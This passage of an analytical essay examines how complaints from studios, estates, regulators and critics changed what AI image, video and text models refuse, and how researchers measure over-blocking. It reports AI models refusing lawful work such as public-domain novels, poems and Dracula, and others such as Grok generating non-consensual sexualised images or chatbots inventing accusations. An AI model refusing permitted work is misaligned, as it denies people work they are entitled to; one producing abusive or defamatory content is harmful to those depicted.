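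ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on 31 July. According to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), the model makes clips of up to 30 seconds and accepts up to 30 images, 10 videos and 10 sound recordings as reference material in one request. Reference material makes filtering harder because a user can upload a picture of SpongeBob and ask the model to animate "him", and a filter that checks only the text has nothing to block.

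Even so, Deadline reported in August that Seedance 2.5 was blocking attempts to copy Hollywood material, citing research summarised in WorldPing's *Seedance 2.5 Is Now Blocking Hollywood Rip-Offs*. Version 2.5 came more than five months after the MPA's letter, enough time for any developer to have improved its filters anyway. But ByteDance had promised this particular improvement when the studios complained, and it carried the stronger protection into its next model.

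### The unpublished memorandum

On 17 August, 17 days after the new version appeared, the MPA and ByteDance announced a memorandum of understanding, the MPA's first agreement with the company. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) says the memorandum sets out a shared framework for maintaining guardrails on Seedance and on ByteDance's image generator, Seedream. It covers both models wherever TikTok, CapCut and the creative app Dreamina offer them, and extends to the separate joint venture that runs TikTok in the United States.

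Both sides credited their talks for the change. Charles Rivkin said the MPA had worked with ByteDance for several months "to implement meaningful guardrails", and ByteDance's general counsel, John Rogovin, promised to keep strengthening them. ByteDance had no obvious need to share credit with its former accuser, though companies have reasons to be polite about a deal they have just signed. In Rivkin's account, Hollywood helped design the refusals as well as sending letters about them.

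*MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* (Knapp, 2026) reports that the MPA and ByteDance did not readily share specifics, and eWeek's *ByteDance, MPA Reach AI Copyright Agreement After Seedance Backlash* (2026) says they had not disclosed the safeguards. The public therefore doesn't know whether the studios supply a list of characters, how ByteDance must respond when the filters miss something, or whether it faces any consequences if it fails. The announcement also doesn't specify how the filters should treat parody.

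Six months earlier the MPA had insisted on measures it could verify. It may now have such measures, but nobody else can verify them. The lyrics agreement, by contrast, is in a public court file, so anyone can read what Anthropic promised and what the publishers can do if it breaks that promise. If future disputes end in private memoranda, outsiders will find it harder to trace refusals to the people who asked for them.

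The memorandum also seems to leave the studios' larger demand unmet. As eWeek points out, it mainly concerns how people use the models and doesn't resolve the disputes over training data, licensing or payment. CODA and the music publishers had also asked for limits on training, but the changes that followed their complaints didn't include them. Complaints have been more successful at changing filters, which are much easier to alter than training data.

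### Midjourney as the comparison

Complaints alone were not enough to make Midjourney change before ByteDance did, even though Disney wrote to Midjourney more than a year before it wrote to ByteDance. The lawsuit that followed against Midjourney was the first by major Hollywood studios against a generative AI company, according to Radel-Cormann's *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (2025).

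In October 2026 VN.ai, a start-up that sells checks of generative AI for copyright infringement, published a comparison of 15 popular models. *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, on the Russian film site Фильм Про, summarised Deadline's report on the results. Midjourney's version 8.1 reproduced studio characters more often than any other model. Seedance 2.5 had improved noticeably since the studios sent letters to ByteDance.

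VN.ai has a commercial interest in finding infringement, because studios have less reason to pay for monitoring if they hear their characters are safe. This interest could inflate the overall figures. It is less likely to explain why Midjourney did worse than Seedance in the same test, unless VN.ai has some reason to favour Seedance's developer, ByteDance.

All 15 models, including Google's Nano Banana, produced a protected character at least once without the user naming it. A single failure is weak evidence of a poor filter, since even one that stops 99% of attempts would have about a 95% chance of letting at least one through in 300 attempts. The result still suggests that Google's refusals had gaps when a prompt described a character without naming it, as Hoag and colleagues found with other models that spring.

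VN.ai also measured "brand safety", meaning whether a model puts a character into scenes that could embarrass its owner, such as violence or drug use. Midjourney failed on 37% of text prompts, and MiniMax's H3 model failed 55% of the time when it made a video from an existing image. These rates are a poor measure of infringement, because a picture that embarrasses the owner can still be a lawful parody. A model that never failed the test might also refuse a good deal of satire.

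Midjourney and MiniMax, the two companies that did badly in these results, are also the two that the studios have sued. Studios tend to sue after a company ignores their letters, so the companies in court were already inclined to resist, and their poor results don't show that lawsuits are ineffective. Anthropic agreed to its lyric guardrails during a lawsuit.

Money may help explain why Midjourney has held out. Disney and Universal listed about 150 works in their complaint. At the maximum of $150,000 per work, damages would come to about $22.5 million, while the studios put Midjourney's 2024 revenue at $300 million. Warner's claims could add to the damages, and a court order restricting the service could hurt Midjourney far more, but neither has happened yet. Meanwhile, the characters bring in customers. Nelson Chu, the founder of VN.ai, calls them an excellent marketing tool that persuades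 people to pay.

The companies that gave in to complaints had more to lose outside court. ByteDance wanted to launch Seedance abroad and has a large video business in the United States. Google runs YouTube, which depends on studios and record labels. OpenAI was hoping to license characters. Midjourney has no comparable business that Hollywood could disrupt. Nationality doesn't explain the difference, since MiniMax is Chinese, like ByteDance, and Midjourney is American, like Google and OpenAI.

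Amazon and Runway fit the same pattern without a public dispute of this kind. Their models refused more often than any others in the test by Hoag and colleagues. Amazon owns the film studio MGM, and Runway sells its tools to filmmakers, so both companies had reason to think their customers and partners might want those refusals.

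## Whether other people's complaints have the same effect

Actors, politicians, parents and women whose photographs strangers have altered also complain about generative models. Being able to license a film library or end a business partnership seemed to help the studios with Google and OpenAI, but few of these people can do either. If AI companies respond to them as readily as to the studios, rights holders have no special influence over what models refuse.

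### Likenesses on Sora

Sora 2 required a living person's consent before anyone could use their face or voice, but it let users make videos of historical figures without permission. Problems arose with both rules within three weeks of the launch on 30 September 2025.

After Sora reproduced Bryan Cranston's likeness without his permission, he alerted SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October, they issued a joint statement with OpenAI and talent agencies, in which OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its guardrails for people who hadn't opted in (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). Cranston therefore got OpenAI to enforce a rule it already had, and the promised protection also covered people who had never complained.

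The estate of Martin Luther King Jr. got an exception to the rule about the dead. Users had made videos of King stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from police. OpenAI blocked all videos of him on 16 October, but only after the estate asked, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*. OpenAI said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that estates should have the final decision. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) explains that in California, heirs own the rights to a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death. Such laws gave estates some leverage, but they probably would not let heirs forbid every satirical video, so OpenAI may have conceded more than it had to.

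Fame alone doesn't explain the result. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, begged people to stop sending her videos of her father, and King's daughter Bernice also wrote "Please stop". Both were appealing to the public, whereas the block on King followed a request from an organisation that could negotiate with OpenAI on his behalf. Cranston also had the support of a union and agents.

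J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen thought the deals were "all well and good if you're famous". Ortutay and O'Brien (2025), in *OpenAI accused of ‘consistent and dangerous pattern’ rushing product to market*, report his complaint that women were still being harassed with fetish videos that got past Sora's ban on nudity. Public Citizen asked OpenAI in November to withdraw the app, but OpenAI kept it running into the following year.

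A famous person is also easier to protect. A filter can check for King's name or compare a face with well-known photographs, but it has no reference photographs of a woman who isn't well known. To protect her, a service has to restrict what users can do with any photograph of a real person.

### Grok and altered photographs

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI added an image editor to Grok, the chatbot built into his social network X. Users could submit a photograph of a woman and ask Grok to undress her. The New York Times (2026) estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women within days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at about 3 million in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

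Women had complained about Grok long before this. Maiberg (2025) described the practice in May 2025 in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X*. The Standard's *Outrage as Grok on X caught in digital sexual abuse scandal* reports that after users altered a picture of a woman named Lindelwa Mabuya, Grok's account apologised to her, admitted "a gap in our safeguards" and promised better filtering. The apology came from the chatbot, so it is poor evidence that the developer had decided to change anything.

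Governments got a faster response. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users. On the deadline, xAI limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, although Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) found that the separate Grok app still worked without a subscription. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Ofcom and California opened investigations. Late on 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit real people into bikinis or underwear.

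That was 16 days after the start of the period the campaign group studied, and the King estate had also waited 16 days from Sora's launch. But OpenAI acted after one estate's request, while X faced investigations on several continents and the loss of two national markets. X's restriction also had large gaps. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the next morning the editing tool was still available to free users, and a free account in California could still generate images of people in bikinis.

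Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and one another, often telling it that the person hadn't consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, a fall that could be due to chance in samples this small. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every equivalent request. Grok's public account had stopped producing images on the earlier scale, so the announcement had some effect on what the public could see.

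Offlimits, a Dutch centre that deals with online sexual abuse, sent xAI and X a formal notice on 4 February and then went to court. At a hearing in March, xAI's lawyers said strict safeguards had been in place since 20 January. But on 9 March, Offlimits had made a sexualised video of a real person from a single photograph. An Amsterdam court ruled against the companies on 26 March, 50 days after the notice, and set a penalty of €100,000 a day for each defendant that failed to comply. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) describes the ruling as the first European injunction of its kind against an image generator.

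The court also rejected xAI's argument that the users who wrote the prompts were responsible. Midjourney and Anthropic make a similar argument in their copyright cases, though the Dutch court was applying privacy law and the Dutch civil code. The order protects people living in the Netherlands, but Offlimits (2026) points out that Grok doesn't check where the people in photographs live, so xAI would have to stop offering the function worldwide. Penalties are capped at €10 million.

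Fame did not guarantee protection from Grok. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated material was still on xAI's platform.

The official investigations have moved slowly. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but its case was still open in mid-October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The European Commission's case, which began in January, was unresolved in early December. Vergnolle found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU had assessed Grok as a risk.

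### A duty to remove and a duty to refuse

In the United States, someone shown in an intimate image published without their consent can now demand its removal under a system that resembles copyright takedown. The Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove the image and any identical copies they know about. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has enforced this duty since 19 May 2026. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation.

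This duty applies after someone has posted the picture. It covers services that provide a forum for users' material, which includes X but might not include a chatbot that gives a picture privately to one person. The FTC (2026) lists 15 companies to which it sent reminders, and none is mainly a chatbot company. A woman can use the Act to have an image of herself removed from X, but not to make Grok refuse to produce another.

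In May 2026, Minnesota banned services that "nudify" real people, with legislators voting 197 to 1 in favour. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that xAI altered Grok in the state after the law took effect, while suing to overturn it. xAI's opposition to the law makes this strong evidence that the law caused the change.

On 4 September, a federal judge refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI nudification. He remarked that xAI would have acted sooner if it "genuinely feared irreparable harm" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). But a federal appeals court sided with xAI and put the ban on hold (CBS News, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*). In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026)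 condemns nudifying apps but considers the law far too broad and probably unconstitutional.

A similar EU ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers both tools built to make such images and AI systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Image generators in Europe therefore need some form of refusal even if no one has complained. The studios want a US court to impose a similar requirement on Midjourney for their characters.

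### Names that ChatGPT would not print

People who said a chatbot had defamed them sometimes got a much cruder refusal. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped whenever it was about to print the name "David Mayer". They soon found other blocked names, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Ars Technica traced the behaviour to a hard-coded filter, a fixed rule that stops an answer before it reaches the user. The filter didn't apply to OpenAI's interface for software developers, so the same model could still print the names there.

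Hood, an Australian mayor, made the best-documented complaint. ChatGPT had falsely stated that he went to prison for bribery, when he had in fact exposed a bribery scandal. TechSpot reports that he threatened to sue in 2023 and that OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out the false statements. Turley, an American law professor, complained publicly about an invented accusation of sexual harassment.

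The reasons for blocking the other names are less certain. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* suggested that OpenAI was blocking names to avoid nuisance legal threats, and dismissed Ars Technica's explanation as speculation. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied that the filter dated from April 2023, after a settlement with Hood. OpenAI said a tool had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and soon unblocked it, so a name on the list doesn't prove that anyone complained.

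For Hood, the filter lasted at least until late 2024, more than a year and a half by Edwards's account. It stopped ChatGPT from repeating the lie, but also from answering accurately about his role in exposing the bribery. The filters also affected other people with the same names. Particle.news' *ChatGPT Blocks Certain Names, Raising Concerns Over AI Content Filters* mentions teachers, who might find that ChatGPT can't finish a class list because one pupil is called David Faber. The incentives favour a crude block, as they do with a single cartoon character.

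Google went further after a complaint from Senator Marsha Blackburn, who later pressed ByteDance over Seedance. At the end of October 2025 she wrote to Google that Gemma, its family of open-weight models, had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Within days Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try its models, saying it had built Gemma for developers and never meant the public to ask it factual questions. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API, and people who had downloaded it could keep running it. Withdrawing Gemma from the website did not correct what the model had learned, and neither did blocking Hood's name in ChatGPT.

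### Parents and state officials

Lawsuits over suicides have led companies to refuse some requests based on the user's age. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. A week later the company announced parental controls, which it launched at the end of September. Sam Altman also wrote that ChatGPT would be trained not to discuss suicide with teenagers, even in creative writing. ChatGPT might therefore refuse to help a 15-year-old with a short story about grief that it would help an adult write.

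Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, responded more slowly but made a bigger change. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son. A year later it announced that it would end open-ended chats for everyone under 18. By then other families had sued and the Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry into companion chatbots, so the change can't be attributed to Garcia's lawsuit alone.

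These changes leave out many of the people now complaining. Ortutay and O'Brien describe seven further lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Restrictions for teenagers would not have applied to the adults. Tech Policy Press reported that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and that eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The October suits are too recent to show whether states can get more from OpenAI than parents did.

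### Political complaints

The quickest and broadest refusal followed complaints that had no obvious legal basis. In February 2024 users of Google's Gemini shared pictures in which it had given historical figures, including Nazi-era German soldiers, the wrong race. Critics accused Google of bias against white people. Within days Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people.

Google said it had tuned the model to show a range of people and hadn't allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The critics had wanted accurate pictures, but for about six months the model wouldn't generate pictures of people at all. Google began restoring the feature in late August, starting with paying customers. The refusal seems to have been a stopgap while engineers repaired the model, unlike the block on Hood's name, which became the solution.

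In July 2025, President Trump cited the same pictures in an order against "woke" AI. He objected that a model had changed the race or sex of the Pope and the Founding Fathers, and he told federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. The order uses the government's spending power instead of a threat of liability. Developers that want federal contracts therefore have a reason to make their models refuse fewer political requests, but nobody has publicly tied a particular refusal, or the removal of one, to the order.

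### What predicts success

| Who complained | What the company restricted | How soon | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| King's estate | Sora videos of King | 16 days after launch | Unclear; the app later closed |
| Cranston and SAG-AFTRA | Sora videos of people who hadn't opted in | 20 days after launch | Unclear; the app later closed |
| Women shown in Grok's images | Edits putting real people in revealing clothing | Eight months after early reports, 16 days into the surge | Gaps remained in March 2026 |
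| Brian Hood | Any mention of his name in ChatGPT | By April 2023, on Edwards's account | At least until late 2024 |
| Senator Blackburn | Access to Gemma in AI Studio | Days | Developers kept access throughout |
| Adam Raine's parents | ChatGPT's conversations with teenagers | A week for the first announcement | Unclear |
| Critics of Gemini's pictures | All pictures of people | Days | About six months |

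A legal claim helps, but it is neither necessary nor enough on its own. Hood, who wasn't famous and had no union, got one of the longest-lasting refusals in the table by credibly threatening to sue. The women in Grok's pictures also had strong claims, under Dutch law, but they needed Offlimits to go to court for them. Gemini's critics had an effect without any legal claim.

The effect of publicity is harder to judge, since almost everyone in the table had press coverage. Coverage of Grok in May 2025 wasn't enough to prevent the far larger surge that winter. Google responded to ridicule within days, perhaps because the pictures embarrassed a company that sells accurate information.

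Organisations help people who can't find or pursue every misuse of their work or image themselves. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs SAG-AFTRA, told NPR (2025) that it wasn't feasible even for rights holders to find every use of their material. A woman who isn't well known has even less chance of doing so, and may never see the picture a stranger has made of her. Offlimits could collect reports, test Grok and follow what xAI's lawyers claimed, none of which Mabuya could easily have done alone.

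Regulators and courts seem to matter most when a company doesn't want to refuse. OpenAI could block King without giving up much, since Sora could still depict thousands of other people. xAI had promoted Grok's "spicy mode" and added restrictions only as governments intervened, and even those were incomplete. Midjourney has likewise kept the characters that attract its subscribers. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the Reuters reporters' prompts without a regulator's deadline, so the developer's own preferences probably explain more than the strength of any one complaint.

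Complaints from people other than the studios therefore also change what models refuse, and Google gave in to its political critics faster than it did to Disney. But rights holders have been better at securing a continuing role. The music publishers can send Anthropic a notice whenever its lyric guardrails fail, and the film studios have a memorandum with ByteDance. Among the other complainants, Offlimits came closest to this, because the court ordered xAI to confirm in writing how it had complied. The woman in the photograph, however, has no comparable way to report a failure in the model and require an answer.

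## How much lawful material filters and refusals block

An over-blocking rate can mean either the share of blocked material that was lawful or the share of lawful material that was blocked. Suppose users ask a model for 950 lawful pictures and 50 unlawful ones, and it refuses 60 requests, 20 of them lawful. A third of its refusals are mistakes, but it has refused only about 2% of the lawful requests. Researchers who study takedown notices and Content ID mostly measure the share of removals that were wrong, while those who test generative models mostly measure the share of lawful requests refused, so their percentages are not comparable.

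### 108 million takedown requests

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, combined three studies of how Section 512 works. The first drew on the interviews with online services described earlier. For the second, they and a team of graduate law students read by hand about 1,800 takedown requests, drawn at random from more than 108 million that the Lumen archive received over six months. Nearly all of the 108 million were requests for Google to remove links from its web search. For the third, they read a separate sample of requests about Google's image search.

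The researchers doubted the validity of 28.4% of the web search requests. Allowing only for sampling error, the true share is between about 26% and 30%. In 4.2% of cases, or about 4.5 million requests over the six months, the link led to something other than the work named in the complaint. About another 15% may not have identified the work or the offending material clearly enough. One in 14 raised a possible fair use defence. Some senders complained about matters other than copyright, and others reported websites that no longer existed. According to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*, NBC Universal was still reporting links to Megaupload long after the file-sharing site had closed.

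Critics reply that a questionable request isn't necessarily invalid, and they have a point. The reviewers could only compare each request with what they found at the link. A request about a dead website removes nothing lawful. A request that describes a film vaguely may still point to a pirated copy, especially since more than two thirds of the requests concerned torrent or file-search sites. Even a link that doesn't match the complaint may lead to a pirated copy of something else. The reviewers may also have missed bad requests, such as those from people who falsely claimed to own a work. The 28.4% figure is therefore a better measure of how carelessly people wrote notices than of how much lawful material disappeared.

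Google did little to correct the carelessness. It acted on 97.5% of requests at the time, according to TorrentFreak. Even if every request it rejected was questionable, it must have granted more than nine in ten of the questionable ones. Karaganis told the site that Google "probably over removes content", and that some services grant every request.

The image search requests were worse. The researchers had serious doubts about 70% of them, but one person had sent 53% of the sample, and all of that person's requests were probably invalid. Without that person's requests, the share falls to about 36%. Most of the remaining senders were individuals and small businesses acting for themselves, so software can't have caused all the errors. Karaganis thought people made more mistakes on average than automated systems, but he objected to automation because it produced too many notices for anyone to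 check.

Google helped to pay for the research, and the results suit a company that wants fewer removal notices. The researchers disclosed the gift and said that no funder directed the work or saw the results before publication. The age of the sample is a bigger problem. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* reports that Google Search processed more than five billion removal requests in 2025, many of them for pages it had never listed, so the old error rate may not apply to recent requests.

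### 2.5 billion claims on YouTube

No outside team has drawn a comparable random sample of Content ID claims in the figures YouTube publishes, which instead count how often uploaders object. In 2025 the system made 2,502,941,368 claims, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes:

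12,840,608 × 0.6742 ≈ 8.66 million overturned claims

YouTube uploaders won nearly 24,000 disputes a day, but these made up only about 0.35% of all claims. That share leaves out every wrong claim that the uploader accepted, so it isn't an error rate. If just 1% of the 2.49 billion undisputed claims were wrong, that would add about 25 million errors, almost three times as many as the disputes uncovered. If 5% were wrong, it would add about 125 million. YouTube's figures don't rule out either possibility. Applying the 67% success rate to all claims would also be misleading, because uploaders are more likely to dispute a claim when they expect to win.

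The 8.66 million is only a rough minimum. YouTube counts a dispute as a win for the uploader if the claimant doesn't answer within 30 days, according to its *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021). Some of those claimants may have been right but not bothered to reply. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube’s Copyright Transparency Report* doubts that waiting 30 days for an answer is much of a victory, but adds that the results show claimants don't reject every dispute automatically.

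Not every overturned claim blocked a video, since rights holders still chose to earn money from more than 90% of their claims in 2025. If one of those claims is wrong, the music teacher who played part of a song in her lesson loses money, but her video stays up.

YouTube treats the low dispute rate as a sign that mistakes are rare, and the high success rate as proof that uploaders have "real recourse". EFF rejected both conclusions when YouTube published its first figures in 2021. EFF argued that people who make videos for a living don't dispute claims because they fear losing their channels to copyright strikes. One music reviewer told EFF that he accepted every claim because fighting could take months, and that he lost most or all of the direct income from his videos as a result.

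YouTube's more detailed figures for the second half of 2023 show that uploaders appealed only 6% of the roughly 1.4 million disputes that claimants rejected. Yet 54% of all appeals succeeded, a figure that includes appeals from people who had skipped the dispute stage. In 2025, 75% succeeded. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, but some of the people who gave up would surely have won. More than a billion claims in the second half of 2023 led to just 2,996 counter-notices.

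These numbers fit EFF's explanation, but they would look much the same if many uploaders thought a dispute wasn't worth the trouble. EFF relied on the experiences of working creators, who have the most to lose from a strike and may not be typical of uploaders. YouTube's claim that disputes often work for people who file them is better supported than its assumption that everyone who doesn't file one agrees with the decision.

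YouTube checks some complaints itself. It rejected about 13% of the removal requests submitted through its public web form in late 2023, roughly half of them as abuse and most of the others as invalid. It rejected only 0.42% because of a possible copyright exception such as fair use. Content ID claims don't get this kind of review before they take effect, and a single bad reference file can affect thousands of videos. YouTube gives the example of a news channel that uploaded NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover. Content ID then made claims against other channels that used the same footage, including NASA's own.

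### Poems that anyone may print

Refusals are most clearly mistaken when a work is out of copyright, because nobody has to decide what counts as fair use. *SHIELD* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) asked eight language models for 100 well-known poems and 100 popular books that were out of copyright in most countries. It requested each text once by title and once by giving only the opening 50 words, then combined the results. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 81% of the prompts for poems and 75% of those for books. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused about 2% of each, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro about 15% to 17%.

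When a user asked Claude 3 for the first 1,000 words of *A Tale of Two Cities*, it answered that this would mean copying "copyrighted material" and offered a summary. Charles Dickens published the novel in 1859, so its copyright has expired. GPT-4o printed old books and poems almost every time, even though OpenAI was facing copyright lawsuits. Music publishers were already suing Anthropic over song lyrics when it released Claude 3, which might have made the company cautious, but lawsuits alone may not explain the refusal.

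A low refusal rate didn't always mean that the user got the poem. A model from the French company Mistral refused only about 1% of the prompts but reproduced little of the text, probably because it had never memorised it. Liu and colleagues identified refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I apologize", so they may have missed refusals worded differently.

These models are now more than two years old, so the results are of historical interest. Later evidence suggests fewer unnecessary refusals of text, though none of it repeats this test. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), researchers asked models to repeat passages from Wikipedia. OpenAI's GPT models occasionally declined on copyright grounds, although anyone may copy Wikipedia's text if they follow its licence. The researchers called these refusals "overly cautious" but treated copyright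 as an occasional reason for refusal among several.

By September 2026, six newer models had almost perfect scores on the usual tests of unnecessary refusal, according to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026). Most of those tests consist of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. A model can answer all of these questions and still refuse other lawful tasks, such as printing a Victorian poem.

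### Dracula in Paris

Eight days after Sora 2 launched in 2025, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails* reported that the model was refusing to generate Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh. When the reporter asked for Dracula hanging out in Paris, Sora 2 returned its error message about third-party content.

All three characters are in the public domain in the United States, but only in their early versions. US copyright on a book, film or drawing from that period lasts for 95 years after publication, so in December 2026 anyone may use works published before 1931. Each later version can have its own copyright, which covers whatever it added:

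| Character | Free to use in the United States | Still under US copyright in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dracula | The count in Bram Stoker's 1897 novel | What Universal's 1931 film added, until the end of the month |
| Mickey Mouse | The character in *Steamboat Willie* and other 1928 cartoons | The sorcerer's apprentice design from *Fantasia* (1940) |
| Winnie-the-Pooh | The bear in A. A. Milne's 1926 book and E. H. Shepard's drawings for it | The design in Disney's films, which began in 1966 |

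Whether copying is lawful also depends on the country. In Britain copyright generally lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so Milne's words are protected there until the end of 2026 and Shepard's drawings until the end of 2046. Disney can also use its Mickey Mouse trademarks to stop a seller from suggesting that Disney made a product, but the trademarks don't give it a new copyright in the 1928 cartoons.

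OpenAI had a plausible reason to worry about Winnie the Pooh, since a model trained on far more depictions of Disney's bear than Shepard's may draw Disney's version unless the user asks for the older one. A filter that checked the finished video could catch this and still allow a bear that followed the 1926 drawings, while a filter on the name blocks both. The refusal of Dracula is harder to defend, because the prompt described nothing from any film and a vampire count can look like almost anyone.

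Users had started complaining on the Saturday when Sam Altman promised rights holders more control. One wrote on Reddit that Sora was now flagging 90% of his requests, and nearly 300 people replied in a thread about the change. Angry users are a poor sample, so the 90% isn't a reliable estimate for the whole service. The complaints do show that people noticed the refusals at once and blamed copyright. Sora was refusing to generate a character from 1897 but still generating Lego figures, and 404 Media found the app full of videos in which those figures complained about the guardrails.

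### Lawful requests for pictures

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, tried to measure unnecessary refusals of pictures more systematically. They used a language model to write 4,600 prompts that sounded risky but that they considered harmless. The prompts covered nine subjects, one of them copyright. The team then wrote a harmful counterpart for each prompt in a smaller selection and tried both sets on several image generators. These are the results for copyright:

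| Service | Refused prompts labelled harmless | Refused prompts labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 47% | 72% |
| Google's Imagen 3 | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's developer interface | 5.5% | 34.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 3% | 11.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.5% | 0% |

The 47% is ChatGPT's refusal rate on prompts that another model often refused, not on all lawful requests involving copyrighted work. Cheng and colleagues deliberately left out easy prompts, so a request to draw a librarian holding a novel would probably not have been included. They tested ChatGPT by hand on only 100 copyright prompts, which leaves a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

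The label "harmless" is doubtful too. The team assumed that using copyrighted material for education was fair use, but courts treat an educational purpose as only one consideration. A panel of three AI models judged 22% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion made from the supposedly harmless copyright prompts to be harmful. Even if the panel was right about all of those prompts and ChatGPT had refused every one, it would still have refused another 25% or so without good reason. That figure is rough and draws on two different samples, but it suggests that the over-blocking was real.

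Refusal rates varied even more among the newer models that Hoag and colleagues tested. Stability AI's hosted models refused about 1% of all prompts, while Amazon's Titan refused about 50%. These figures don't measure over-blocking, because the researchers didn't try to separate lawful requests from unlawful ones. Their simplest prompts asked for "a depiction of" someone or something without giving a purpose.

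The two Amazon models and Runway's refused nearly every prompt that named a character or celebrity, and most of the prompts with names that they accepted asked for company logos. They would therefore also refuse lawful requests such as parodies, news illustrations and pictures of the 1928 Mickey Mouse, unless adding a word such as "parody" changes the outcome, which the researchers didn't test.

### What an auditor would need

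People who test refusals have to invent their prompts, because only the developer knows what users ask for. They have no public archive of real requests like the one Urban and colleagues sampled. Cheng and colleagues' results therefore depend on what they imagined people might want. An ordinary user may hit unnecessary refusals far less often than their table suggests, while a political cartoonist may hit them more often.

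An auditor needs about 1,800 lawful prompts to measure a refusal rate of around 5% to within one percentage point. Running them would cost roughly $73 at four cents a picture. The harder job is choosing prompts that resemble what users type and getting lawyers to agree on which ones are lawful.

An auditor of refusals also has no removed item to examine and usually no appeals to count. Auditing is even harder when a service silently draws a different character, because its records may list the request as successful. The auditor then has to compare the picture with the request to find the substitution.

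The reasons stated in refusals are also not always reliable. When GPT models refused to repeat Wikipedia passages, the refusals often cited length, but the same models handled longer requests, so the researchers doubted this explanation. An auditor who counted only refusals that mentioned copyright might miss some that were due to copyright and include some that weren't. She would also have to repeat the test often, because a developer can change a filter at any time without announcing it.

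Researchers can study the internal activity of models whose weights are published. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, using software trained to sort the two models' internal activity into patterns that both shared and patterns that only one had. Although the software was not directed to look for copyright, it found a pattern in OpenAI's model that the researchers could strengthen or weaken to turn copyright refusals on or off.

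The method could help an auditor find a refusal that the developer never announced, but she would still need a set of prompts to measure how many lawful requests that refusal blocks. She would also need the model's weights, which the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish for their main models. Services such as Sora also depend heavily on filters that run separately on the company's servers, and she couldn't see those even with the weights.

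Developers could solve much of this by publishing how many prompts they refuse on copyright grounds and letting outside reviewers read a random sample with users' names removed. Even a count as limited as YouTube's would give outsiders a total and let them check whether refusals rose after a studio complained.

### What a stricter filter costs

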